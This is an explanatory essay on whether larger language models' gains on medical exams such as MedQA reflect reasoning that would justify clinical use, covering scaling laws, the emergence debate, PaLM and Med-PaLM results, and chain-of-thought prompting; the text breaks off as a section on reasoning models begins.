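# Does better reasoning in larger language models justify using them for clinical tasks?

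## Model scale, reasoning and clinical tasks

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Doctors and patients have begun asking these systems medical questions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of models on medical tests, lists hospital administration, patient-facing chatbots and clinical decision support among the uses that researchers have explored. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient.

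One argument for using language models for clinical tasks is that larger models score better on tests that seem to require reasoning, including medical exams, and that reasoning is a large part of clinicians' work, so larger models should be useful to clinicians. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what "reasoning" means and how much of clinical work exams cover.

### How a language model comes to answer questions

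Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training repeatedly compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. Nobody enters medical rules, so a model that can sensibly continue a sentence beginning "the most likely diagnosis is" can do so because its training text contained a lot of writing about illness.

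Model scale means the size of a model, measured by its number of parameters or by the computation that went into training it. GPT-3, which OpenAI researchers presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Its makers, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, also trained a series of smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, to see what size changed. They counted computation in a simple way. Passing one token through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections to the parameters brings the total to three times that. Each parameter therefore costs about six operations per token, which gives

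C ≈ 6 × N × D

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need ten years for that.

Some newer models have a huge number of parameters but take comparatively little computation to train, because they send each token through only a fraction of those parameters. Some companies also don't disclose their models' sizes. OpenAI never published one for GPT-4, and Warner and colleagues put commercial models in a separate class alongside four classes based on size. The largest model that anyone could download in July 2026 had 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3.

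After this training, a model continues text, which may not be what a user wants. Brown and colleagues got GPT-3 to perform tasks by describing or demonstrating them in the text, without changing the model's parameters. They gave it only an instruction (zero-shot prompting), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or typically 10 to 100 worked examples followed by an unfinished one (few-shot). On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Across tasks, the benefit of examples often grew with model size. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it has already seen in training. A similar doubt applies to medical exam scores.

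Instruction tuning changes the parameters again. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as tasks phrased in plain instructions and trained a model of 137 billion parameters further on the mixture. They kept whole families of tasks out of the training to test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general. When neither model was given examples, the tuned model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Tuning improved the performance of models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on unfamiliar tasks, but worsened that of models with 8 billion or fewer. The team suggested that this may be because the small models used all their capacity on the training tasks. That size threshold dates from 2021. In 2026 tests by Warner and colleagues, Qwen3 4B Thinking, a model of 4 billion parameters, outscored the average model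 of the next size class up.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Users can often elicit one by asking for it. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write long chains of thought before answering.

### What clinicians do, and what an exam question leaves

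Clinicians gather and prioritise information, form a picture of the problem, weigh a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings), plan management under uncertainty, and reflect on their own thinking. This account comes from *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a study that will compare models with doctors and students. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical reasoning as a cycle in which the first findings suggest candidate diagnoses, the clinician works out what else each one would produce, and further questions and tests either strengthen the case for one candidate or send the clinician back to the list.

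A 27-year-old man might come to urgent care with pain on urination. The clinician starts with little more than that complaint. When asked about sex, the man says that he and his girlfriend always use condoms. Only when asked about recent travel does he say that he had unprotected sex with someone else on a trip to Cancun. The clinician examines him and orders a urine test and a culture. The urine contains white blood cells, but the culture grows nothing. Chlamydia now looks likely, so the clinician treats him and has an awkward conversation with him about his girlfriend.

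The man's case comes from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Jin, Pan and colleagues assembled it from real and mock exams freely available online (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). MedQA presents his case as a vignette, a short description of a patient written for teaching or testing. Someone has already asked about the travel and ordered the right tests. The reader gets the results and has to pick one of four possible causes: chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis or the syphilis bacterium.

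| Stage | In the clinic | In a MedQA question |
|---|---|---|
| Collect findings | Question and examine the patient; decide what matters | The text supplies them |
| Form a differential diagnosis | Think of the candidates unprompted | The answer options supply a short list |
| Choose tests | Decide whether a test is worth its delay, cost and risk | Sometimes the point of the question; otherwise the results are in the text |
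| Revise | Go back to the list as results arrive or the patient changes | Absent, since all the information comes at once |
| Treat | Choose a treatment, follow up, change course | Sometimes the point of the question, without the follow-up |

The exam tests more than recall of isolated facts. Jin and colleagues found that 98 of 100 randomly sampled US questions described a patient. Across the collection, such questions ask for the most likely diagnosis, the right treatment, the examination needed, a mechanism or an outcome. Interpreting a case that someone else has assembled is also part of clinical work, since doctors who want a colleague's opinion often provide a similar description. But each question isolates one decision and lists the best answer among the options. Agha and colleagues point out that choosing among tests and treatments when the answer is not obvious is now considered a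 separate domain of reasoning, and an exam with an answer key has trouble testing it.

The English part of MedQA has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them reserved for testing, and comes in four-option and five-option versions. Ren and colleagues found that many of the questions refer to an image the dataset does not include. Most comparisons also use three other datasets. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) has about 193,000 questions in the style of Indian postgraduate entrance exams. They cover 21 subjects and average some 13 tokens, against 117 in MedQA. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses research abstracts instead of exam questions. The test-taker reads an abstract with its conclusion removed and answers the article's own question with yes, no or maybe, on 1,000 items labelled by experts. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging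 Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MedBullets, which has 308 questions in the style of Steps 2 and 3, the later stages of the US exam, each with a written explanation of the right and wrong options.

Steps 2 and 3 are supposed to demand clinical reasoning, while Step 1 relies mainly on textbook knowledge. Chen and colleagues divided the MedQA test questions into these two groups and tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on both. It answered 78% of the Step 1 questions and 80% of the Step 2 and 3 questions correctly. This could be a sign that the model reasoned, but it is equally possible that a language model can answer the later questions without the reasoning a student would need.

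### Three senses of "reasoning"

A single correct answer to a question that people must reason through is weak evidence that a system reasoned. Jin and colleagues described the patient cases in MedQA as needing several steps of reasoning, since a reader must often infer the diagnosis before choosing a treatment, but that describes how a person solves them. The same team also tested a search engine that only matched words in the question and options against medical textbooks. It scored 36%, where guessing gives 25%, and the best language model they tried in 2020 scored 36.7%. The search engine did well when a case contained distinctive terms. For example, recurrent headaches on alternating sides, worse with loud sounds or bright light and accompanied by nausea, led it to passages on migraine.

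Reasoning as performance, the least demanding sense of reasoning, means reaching right answers on new cases. The cases must be new because a model may have memorized the answer to a question in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The MedBullets questions date from April 2022 to December 2023, and none appear in MedQA. On the four-option versions, GPT-4 scored 79% on MedQA and 66% on MedBullets. Chen and colleagues concluded that the newer questions are harder, but GPT-4 could also have scored higher on MedQA because it had memorized answers to the older questions. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

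In a stronger sense, reasoning means sensitivity, or giving answers that change when, and only when, the relevant facts change. *Green Shielding* (2026) gives an example using a MedQA patient, a 66-year-old man with three months of fatigue. In the original case, his blood count is badly abnormal and a smear shows immature cells with needle-shaped inclusions, which point to acute myeloid leukaemia. The altered version drops the vital signs and test results, leaving little beyond his medical history, his drinking and an enlarged spleen. Many conditions could explain these remaining findings, so a system that still named the leukaemia with full confidence would be responding to something other than the evidence. Changing his age to 67 or shuffling the answer options, however, should make no difference. Ordinary exam scores barely measure this sensitivity, because each question appears in only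 one form.

Reasoning can also mean a process of reaching answers through steps that actually produce them. The text of a model's chain of thought is separate from the computation that yields its answer, although it looks like direct evidence of these steps. The degree to which the text reports what actually produced the answer is called faithfulness. Agha and colleagues note that a correct final answer "does not prove that the reasoning is sound". Their planned rating scale, with 13 subdomains, will grade the quality of the written reasoning, but not whether it matches the internal computation. A high grade would therefore indicate a good written clinical argument without showing that the model reached its answer that way.

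In people, too, answering correctly, adapting to relevant changes and accurately explaining the answer can be separate abilities. A student who has memorised last year's exam may do well on this year's if enough questions recur, but struggle when a detail changes. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance and respond correctly to every relevant variation in it, but give reasons that are partly reconstructed afterwards.

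### The argument from scale, step by step

Written out in full, the argument for clinical use runs as follows.

1. Larger models score better on medical tests.
2. The gain reflects better reasoning.
3. That reasoning carries over to real patients.
4. Using it improves care.

The least contested claim is that larger models tend to score higher. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models and found that larger ones usually outperformed smaller ones.

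One influential interpretation is that the gain comes from better reasoning. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, report that others have attributed excellent exam performance partly to "emergent reasoning capabilities", meaning abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. But a bigger model may also simply store more medical facts, remember more test questions, or be better at following the test's format. In preliminary experiments by Warner and colleagues, models chose the right answer but lost the mark because they wrote it in an unexpected form. Smaller models did this more often, and the team had to build a more tolerant grading function. With a stricter grader, part of the larger models' apparent advantage would have come from formatting their answers correctly.

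A higher score on a medical exam does not necessarily mean better performance on clinical tasks. Ren and colleagues built a test from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions, in which a model must identify a patient's missing medication or the procedures performed from eight options. m1-7B-23K, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra medical training, scored 72% on the MedQA exam, compared with 58% for the general model it started from. On the hospital records, it scored 39% and the general model scored 40%. Larger models did better on the records. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 64%, while the best model under 10 billion parameters scored 44%. These results are consistent with the case for larger models, but Ren and colleagues consider their performance short of what deployment requires.

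Improved care depends on people as much as on the model. A correct suggestion helps only if the clinician acts on it and would otherwise have done something worse. The benefit shrinks if the same clinician also accepts the model's mistakes.

The argument that better reasoning justifies clinical use is easiest to believe when "reasoning" changes meaning partway through. Exam scores are evidence of reasoning as performance, on cases that resemble the exam. Using a model on a ward requires reasoning as sensitivity, because with real patients some facts are missing, some are irrelevant and some change overnight. If clinicians are to check a recommendation by reading the model's stated reasons, reasoning as process is also required. Evidence for one of these kinds of reasoning is not automatically evidence for the others.

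A trial that measured patient outcomes could support the claim about care directly, without settling what goes on inside the model. But new models appear faster than such trials produce results. Even for a study that uses written cases and no patients, Agha and colleagues fixed the model versions in June 2026 and expect results in winter 2027. Most published clinical studies tested models several generations older than those of December 2026, so it is tempting to substitute the trend in scale for the missing trials.

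## How medical exam scores rise with model size, and whether the rise is sudden

Larger models do better on medical exams, but the scores could rise steadily or jump. A developer can estimate a larger model's score from the results of smaller ones if the rise is steady, but not if it is sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave sudden rises their usual name, emergence. It defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack altogether, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from them. On a graph of score against scale, scores stay near random guessing up to some size and then climb well above it.

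"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" took its examples from published tests and measured scale mainly by the number of operations used in training. GPT-3 models began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. On maths word problems, asking for a chain of thought worked better than asking for the answer directly only from about 10²³ operations, which corresponded to 68 billion parameters in Google's LaMDA models.

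One of their cases shows how badly people can misjudge what scale will do. On a test of whether models understand words in context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. OpenAI suspected the model's basic design was the cause and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

However, Wei and colleagues didn't think any ability requires a fixed model size. On 14 tasks where models with 137 and 175 billion parameters had scored near chance, a PaLM model with 62 billion did better, possibly because of better training data. They expected the size needed for an ability to fall as training improved.

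### PaLM at three sizes

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), from a Google team, provides the clearest early measurement in medicine. The team tested PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, along with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. All three sizes of PaLM were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, which took about 3.7 × 10²², 2.9 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations (estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens). Each prompt contained a few worked examples, and the model answered without writing out any steps.

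| Test (score from guessing) | Model | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, four options (25%) | PaLM | 25.7% | 40.9% | 58.9% |
| | Flan-PaLM | 35.4% | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| MedMCQA (25%) | PaLM | 26.7% | 43.4% | 54.5% |
| | Flan-PaLM | 34.5% | 46.2% | 56.5% |
| PubMedQA (33%) | PaLM | 34.0% | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | 77.2% | 79.0% |

PaLM's results on MedQA fit the definition of an emergent ability. On a test of 1,273 questions, guessing would usually score between about 22.5% and 27.5%, so the smallest model's 25.7% is not evidence of medical ability. The middle model scores well above chance. Singhal and colleagues suggested that strong performance on medical questions may be an emergent ability when models also receive the right further training.

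But the rise looks much less sudden when measured per doubling in model size. Each step up in the table multiplies the number of parameters by roughly eight. PaLM gained 15.2 points on MedQA from the first step and 18.0 from the second, or 5.1 and 5.8 points per doubling. A straight line through the two smaller models' scores, plotted against doublings in size, would have predicted 57% for the largest model, which scored 58.9%. On MedMCQA, the gain per doubling shrank from 5.7 points to 3.6. So the largest model's scores were fairly predictable once a smaller model had scored above chance. The 8-billion-parameter model's chance-level score gave no way to predict where the rise would start, and three sizes are too few to show how sharp that start was.

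Instruction tuning makes it even harder to tell where the rise begins. The smallest Flan-PaLM model scored 35.4% on MedQA, about ten points above chance, while the PaLM model of the same size scored near chance. Measured on Flan-PaLM, the ability isn't emergent over this range, because the smallest model already has it. Tuning added 9.7 points at 8 billion parameters, 5.2 at 62 billion and only 1.4 at 540 billion. Possibly the small model had learned some medical knowledge but often failed to apply it to exam questions, while the large model needed less help with that.

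On PubMedQA, the test based on research abstracts, tuning mattered more than size. The smallest Flan-PaLM beat the largest PaLM by over 12 points with less than a fiftieth of the parameters. Untuned PaLM's score fell slightly between 62 and 540 billion parameters, but with 500 test questions, a drop of under three points may be chance. Flan-PaLM's best score of 79.0% was also about as high as the test can measure, since a single human annotator scores 78.0%.

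More parameters meant higher scores within one model family trained in one way, but size explains little of the difference in scores between families or across years. Singhal and colleagues listed earlier MedQA results for GPT-Neo and PubMedGPT, which both had 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-Neo scored 33.3%, while PubMedGPT, trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, scored 50.3%. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, scored 44.4%. A 2026 model with 9 billion parameters scored 91.9%, far above the largest PaLM.

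The largest model might also have done better by memorising test questions. PaLM's developers had compared the small and large models on test sets that overlapped with the training data, and the gap was similar when they removed the overlap. Singhal and colleagues concluded that memorisation alone does not explain the gain from scale, though this comparison is only indirect evidence about MedQA.

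### Chain of thought and voting in the largest model

The largest Flan-PaLM was trained with about twenty times the computation at which chain-of-thought prompting had started to help with maths problems. Singhal and colleagues worked with clinicians to write examples of step-by-step medical reasoning and put them in the prompt, but this did not bring the improvement they expected. The score on MedQA stayed at 60.3%, while MedMCQA fell from 56.5% to 53.6% and PubMedQA from 79.0% to 77.2%. Results on the medical parts of MMLU were mixed. Medical genetics rose from 70.0% to 75.0%, but professional medicine, which has patient cases much like those in MedQA, fell from 83.8% to 76.5%.

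This weakens the idea that scale had unlocked a general ability to reason in steps. Such an ability should also have helped with patient cases, which the team itself described as needing complex multi-step reasoning. Either the model could already answer most of the questions it got right without writing out its steps, or the steps introduced errors about as often as they corrected them. The result applies to a 2022 model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought.

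Self-consistency did help on two of the three benchmarks. This method has the model write several chains of thought for each question and uses the most common final answer. With 11 chains per question, the MedQA score rose to 67.6%, a record at the time, and the MedMCQA score rose by about one point, but the PubMedQA score fell to 75.2%. Voting can help even when a single chain does not, because incorrect chains tend to lead to different answers while correct ones lead to the same answer.

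The votes also helped identify which answers to trust. The team sampled 41 chains per question and withheld the answer when too few agreed. With 45% of its answers withheld, the model got 82.5% of the remaining MedQA questions right. For clinical decision support, this may be more useful than a few points of average accuracy, if someone competent handles the questions the model declines.

### What clinicians thought of the answers

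Exam scores don't measure how well a model explains an illness to a worried person, so Singhal and colleagues also had nine clinicians rate long written answers to 140 health questions from the public. The answers came from the largest Flan-PaLM, a version of it called Med-PaLM, and other clinicians. Each answer had one rater, who didn't know its source.

To make Med-PaLM, the team left all 540 billion parameters unchanged and trained 1.84 million extra numbers that act like a permanent prefix to the prompt. They used 40 training examples with answers written by clinicians.

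| Share of answers that, in the raters' view | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with scientific consensus | 62% | 93% | 93% |
| could lead to harm | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| left out important information | 47% | 15% | 11% |
| contained wrong or inappropriate content | 16% | 19% | 1% |
| showed incorrect reasoning | 14% | 10% | 2% |

The model that held the MedQA record gave potentially harmful answers to almost a third of ordinary health questions. For 11% of its answers, the rater thought the harm could be severe or even fatal. Forty good examples removed most of this problem with almost no increase in scale. When the team applied the same method to multiple-choice questions, the MedQA score stayed about the same, at 67.2%. The model's advice had become safer without a better exam score, and Singhal and colleagues wrote that "scale alone is insufficient".

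Med-PaLM left out much less information than Flan-PaLM but included slightly more wrong content, possibly because its answers were longer. Clinicians hardly ever included wrong content. This difference doesn't appear in the harm ratings, which are subjective estimates by one person per answer. Since the raters saw no answers from the smaller models, the study can't show whether harmful advice becomes rarer as models grow.

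### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models get bigger. As an illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that it follows a power law,

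loss = (N / c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability of getting a single token right is then

p = e^(−loss)

which also rises smoothly with N. Now suppose that the task is to write a number with L digits, one token each, and that the grader gives a mark only if every digit is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a mark is

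accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

When p rises gradually, p raised to a power stays nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. The table shows this for 5 tokens, and for 20 to show the effect of length. It also gives the average number of wrong tokens out of 5, which is 5 × (1 − p).

| p, chance that one token is right | All 5 right | Average number wrong out of 5 | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
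| 0.60 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 0.00004 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

Counting wrong tokens shows steady progress across the three models, but giving credit only for fully correct 20-token answers makes the ability seem absent in the first two and new in the third.

Measured scores show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes figures for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Taking cube roots gives the accuracy per digit that would produce these scores for a three-digit answer: about 22%, 43% and 93%. The rise from 43% to 93% isn't very surprising, since the largest model is about thirteen times the size of the middle one. These per-digit figures are rough, because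 a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits, so errors in addition are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues also admit that their formula is an approximation.

They also tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the team marked only complete answers, performance on the longer ones jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to make the answer correct, performance improved smoothly. The original tests had too few questions to distinguish a very low score from zero. When the team generated many more, they found that even the small models got more complete answers right than would be expected by chance.

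Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, for models they couldn't query. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced an "emergent" ability in image recognition, where nobody had reported one, by giving a network credit only if it classified several images in a row correctly. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities are products of the scoring, but did not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

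A MedQA answer is a single letter, so L is 1 and raising to the power L doesn't bend the curve. But multiple-choice marking can also make scores rise suddenly. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.27 and a wrong one 0.29 gets no mark. A slightly better model that reverses the two numbers gets full marks, though it is hardly more certain. If many questions switched from wrong to right at the same model size, the exam score would jump. Medical questions vary a lot in difficulty, so they are more likely to switch at different sizes, which would produce a gradual rise like the one across PaLM's three sizes.

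### When a jump in usefulness is real

"Mirage" is a good word for a jump that disappears under a different scoring rule when researchers are free to choose the rule, but in a clinic they often aren't. The man with chlamydia from the MedQA example needed a clinician who asked about travel, thought of the right infection, ordered suitable tests, understood why the culture grew nothing, and chose the right drug. A system that gets each of these five steps right 80% of the time will get the whole case right 33% of the time. At 95% per step, it will get 77% of cases right. Accuracy on each step has risen by 15 percentage points without a sudden jump, but clinicians would reasonably see the system as having gone from useless to promising.

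The same formula is a reason for caution about high scores. If a model is right 99% of the time on single questions, and a hospital stay involves 20 decisions of similar difficulty that all have to be right, the model will get at least one wrong in 18% of stays.

In clinical work, the chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula suggests. One wrong step doesn't always ruin the case, because a nurse may notice an impossible dose, or a test result may contradict the first diagnosis and prompt the team to reconsider. But one error can also lead to another, since a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis will probably order the wrong tests as well. Some steps also matter far more than others. Evaluations should measure success on the whole task as well as on its parts, because the two are likely to improve at very different rates.

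### Jumps that survive a change of scoring rule

Wei and colleagues had considered whether scoring explained the jumps before Schaeffer and colleagues developed the idea. They checked six tasks and found that the loss was improving even at sizes where the ordinary scores were flat, which supports hidden progress. But they called the explanation incomplete, because many jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be completely right. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that multiple-choice marking is also discontinuous. When they took tasks on which LaMDA models seemed to have emergent abilities and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

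In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a jump that did not go away. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same kind of text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 datasets. On eight of these, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of maths problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then started to climb. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%. The threshold was the same for all three model sizes.

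The question format can't fully explain MMLU's threshold, because one of the eight datasets with steady progress also consists of multiple-choice exam questions, though their answers are in an accompanying text. Du and colleagues think the threshold exists because MMLU is harder, as it requires knowledge from outside the question.

Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy with continuous measures. The probability that the models assigned to the right option stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by assigning each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can approach that value by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at identifying the right ones. On this point Du and colleagues seem to have the better argument,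 at least for exams, because a smoother measure doesn't necessarily measure the ability in question.

A threshold in loss also explains why people saw thresholds in size. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters roughly as

loss = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability appears once the loss drops below some value η, it appears once

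N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

which is a minimum size. With more or better text, a smaller model can reach the same loss and gain the same ability. Du and colleagues point to LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens. The number 2.2 has no meaning outside their experiment, however, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software cuts it into tokens.

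*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar evidence in an artificial task, in which models resume a sequence they have seen before. Larger models gained the ability after fewer training examples, but models of almost every size gained it at about the same loss. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a theory of such thresholds, in which parts of the network that memorise compete with parts that generalise. If that theory is right, what happens at the threshold would matter a good deal for medicine, but an exam score alone can't show which parts produced an answer.

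### Luck in training

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size, because training a large model is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the random choices made at the start and during training. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size.

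A single series of models can therefore show a sudden jump or a smooth rise depending on luck. If the small model comes from the group that failed and the next larger one from the group that succeeded, the ability appears to emerge suddenly. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule hadn't created them. Some minimum size was still necessary, since models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide the team made them.

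Their experiment with exam questions is closer to medicine. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values 80 times, and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies of the smaller model scored near 0%, and others scored 25% or above. The scores near 0% were far worse than guessing because those copies didn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. All copies of the larger model scored around or above the level of guessing. Much of this jump therefore came from learning how to answer an exam question, which has little to do with the subject of the exam. The procedure only imitates training from scratch, and both models are tiny by the standards of 2026. Still, the result fits the large benefit that the smallest PaLM model got from instruction tuning.

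*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly. The study used Pythia, a set of small public models with copies saved throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten differently initialised models of each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of digits it had already seen once. Some of the smallest models never learned this, while all of those with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Each successful model learned it abruptly, at an unpredictable point in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

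The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Before the jump, the relevant parts of the network spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. To test whether this change caused the new ability, Baherwani and colleagues transferred the attention patterns of up to 16 of these parts from the version of the model saved just after the jump to the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The result is unusually direct evidence that a jump can reflect a real change inside a model, though nobody has shown that anything as complicated as a diagnosis depends on a similar change.

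Researchers still disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents emergent abilities as one of the most interesting results of scaling, but notes that others regard them as a product of how the models are scored.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think people on all sides of the debate use the word "emergence" too loosely. In physics, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new, much shorter description of it works. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density without following individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

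They list five signs, at least some of which should be present: a new internal organisation that arises as the system grows; an abrupt change that brings such an organisation with it; compressed internal representations that the system actually uses; new building blocks for encoding regularities; and the use of abilities from one task to solve different ones. The first four describe the inside of the system, so a graph of exam scores can't establish them. For a medical model, relevant evidence might be a compact internal representation of heart failure that the model uses to read X-ray reports, explain swollen ankles and choose drugs.

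They also argue that a sudden improvement is not enough to make an ability emergent. A computer program may do nothing useful until its last piece is in place and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its performance emergent. If training gradually writes something like a program into the network, the jump in performance when that program is complete is not emergent either. The five-step clinical case fits this account quite well. The jump in success is real and matters to patients, but it gives no reason to think the system has begun to work in a new way.

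Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they define as solving many problems with a few flexible ideas. A calculator, for example, is highly capable but not at all intelligent. They see incomplete evidence that language models have emergent capabilities, and no evidence yet that they have emergent intelligence. A hospital might be content with capability, since it already relies on calculators, but the difference would matter for a patient unlike any in the training data.

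Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same sense as complex phenomena in physics or biology, because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the simple arithmetic of its individual units. He thinks arguments about scoring rules and loss thresholds miss this point. He also stresses that networks are sensitive to small differences, citing research in which changing one starting value by about 10⁻¹⁰ altered the outcome of training as much as a new random start. That makes the differences between Zhao and colleagues' training runs less surprising. But Havlík's definition covers almost anything a large network does, including its mistakes, so knowing that diagnostic ability is emergent in this sense wouldn't help a doctor decide whether to rely on it.

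### What a hospital can take from the dispute

No one can determine a safe model size from these graphs. The thresholds seen in 2022 applied to particular models with particular training data, and much smaller models have since reached the same scores. A hospital that asks how many parameters a product has will learn something about its running costs but little about its medical ability.

The research on training runs suggests that test results apply only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model of the same size or trained the same way. If a company retrains a model in the same way, the new version could differ from the old one on tasks where success is all or nothing. How far this holds for the largest models is unknown, because nobody trains 200 of them to compare the results. Testing each new version before it replaces the old one is a precaution that costs far less than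 such an experiment.

Developers who want to forecast clinical usefulness should measure success on each step of a task as well as on whole cases. The success rate on whole cases may stay close to zero for several generations of models while performance on the steps improves, and then rise within a single generation. Someone who looked only at whole cases would dismiss the technology and be unprepared for the rise.

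Knowing whether scores rise suddenly or gradually would not show whether larger models reason better about patients. A smooth rise in accuracy per token could come from more stored facts, better inference or both, as could a threshold in loss. Some small models' exam scores jumped merely because the models learned to give a valid answer, so a sudden rise is not evidence of reasoning. Medical students also improve gradually, so gradual improvement does not count against it.

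## Writing out steps and training models to reason

PaLM's exam scores rose because the models got bigger. A model can also score higher without getting bigger if it writes more before answering. In 2022, researchers tried to get this effect by asking models for a chain of thought. Developers have since trained models to write long chains unprompted, and much of the recent talk about AI "reasoning" is about these models.

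### Why written steps can help

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, about two operations per parameter. If it has to reply to an exam question with a single letter, it must work out the answer while reading the question, however hard the question is. If it first writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it gets 300 more passes through the network.

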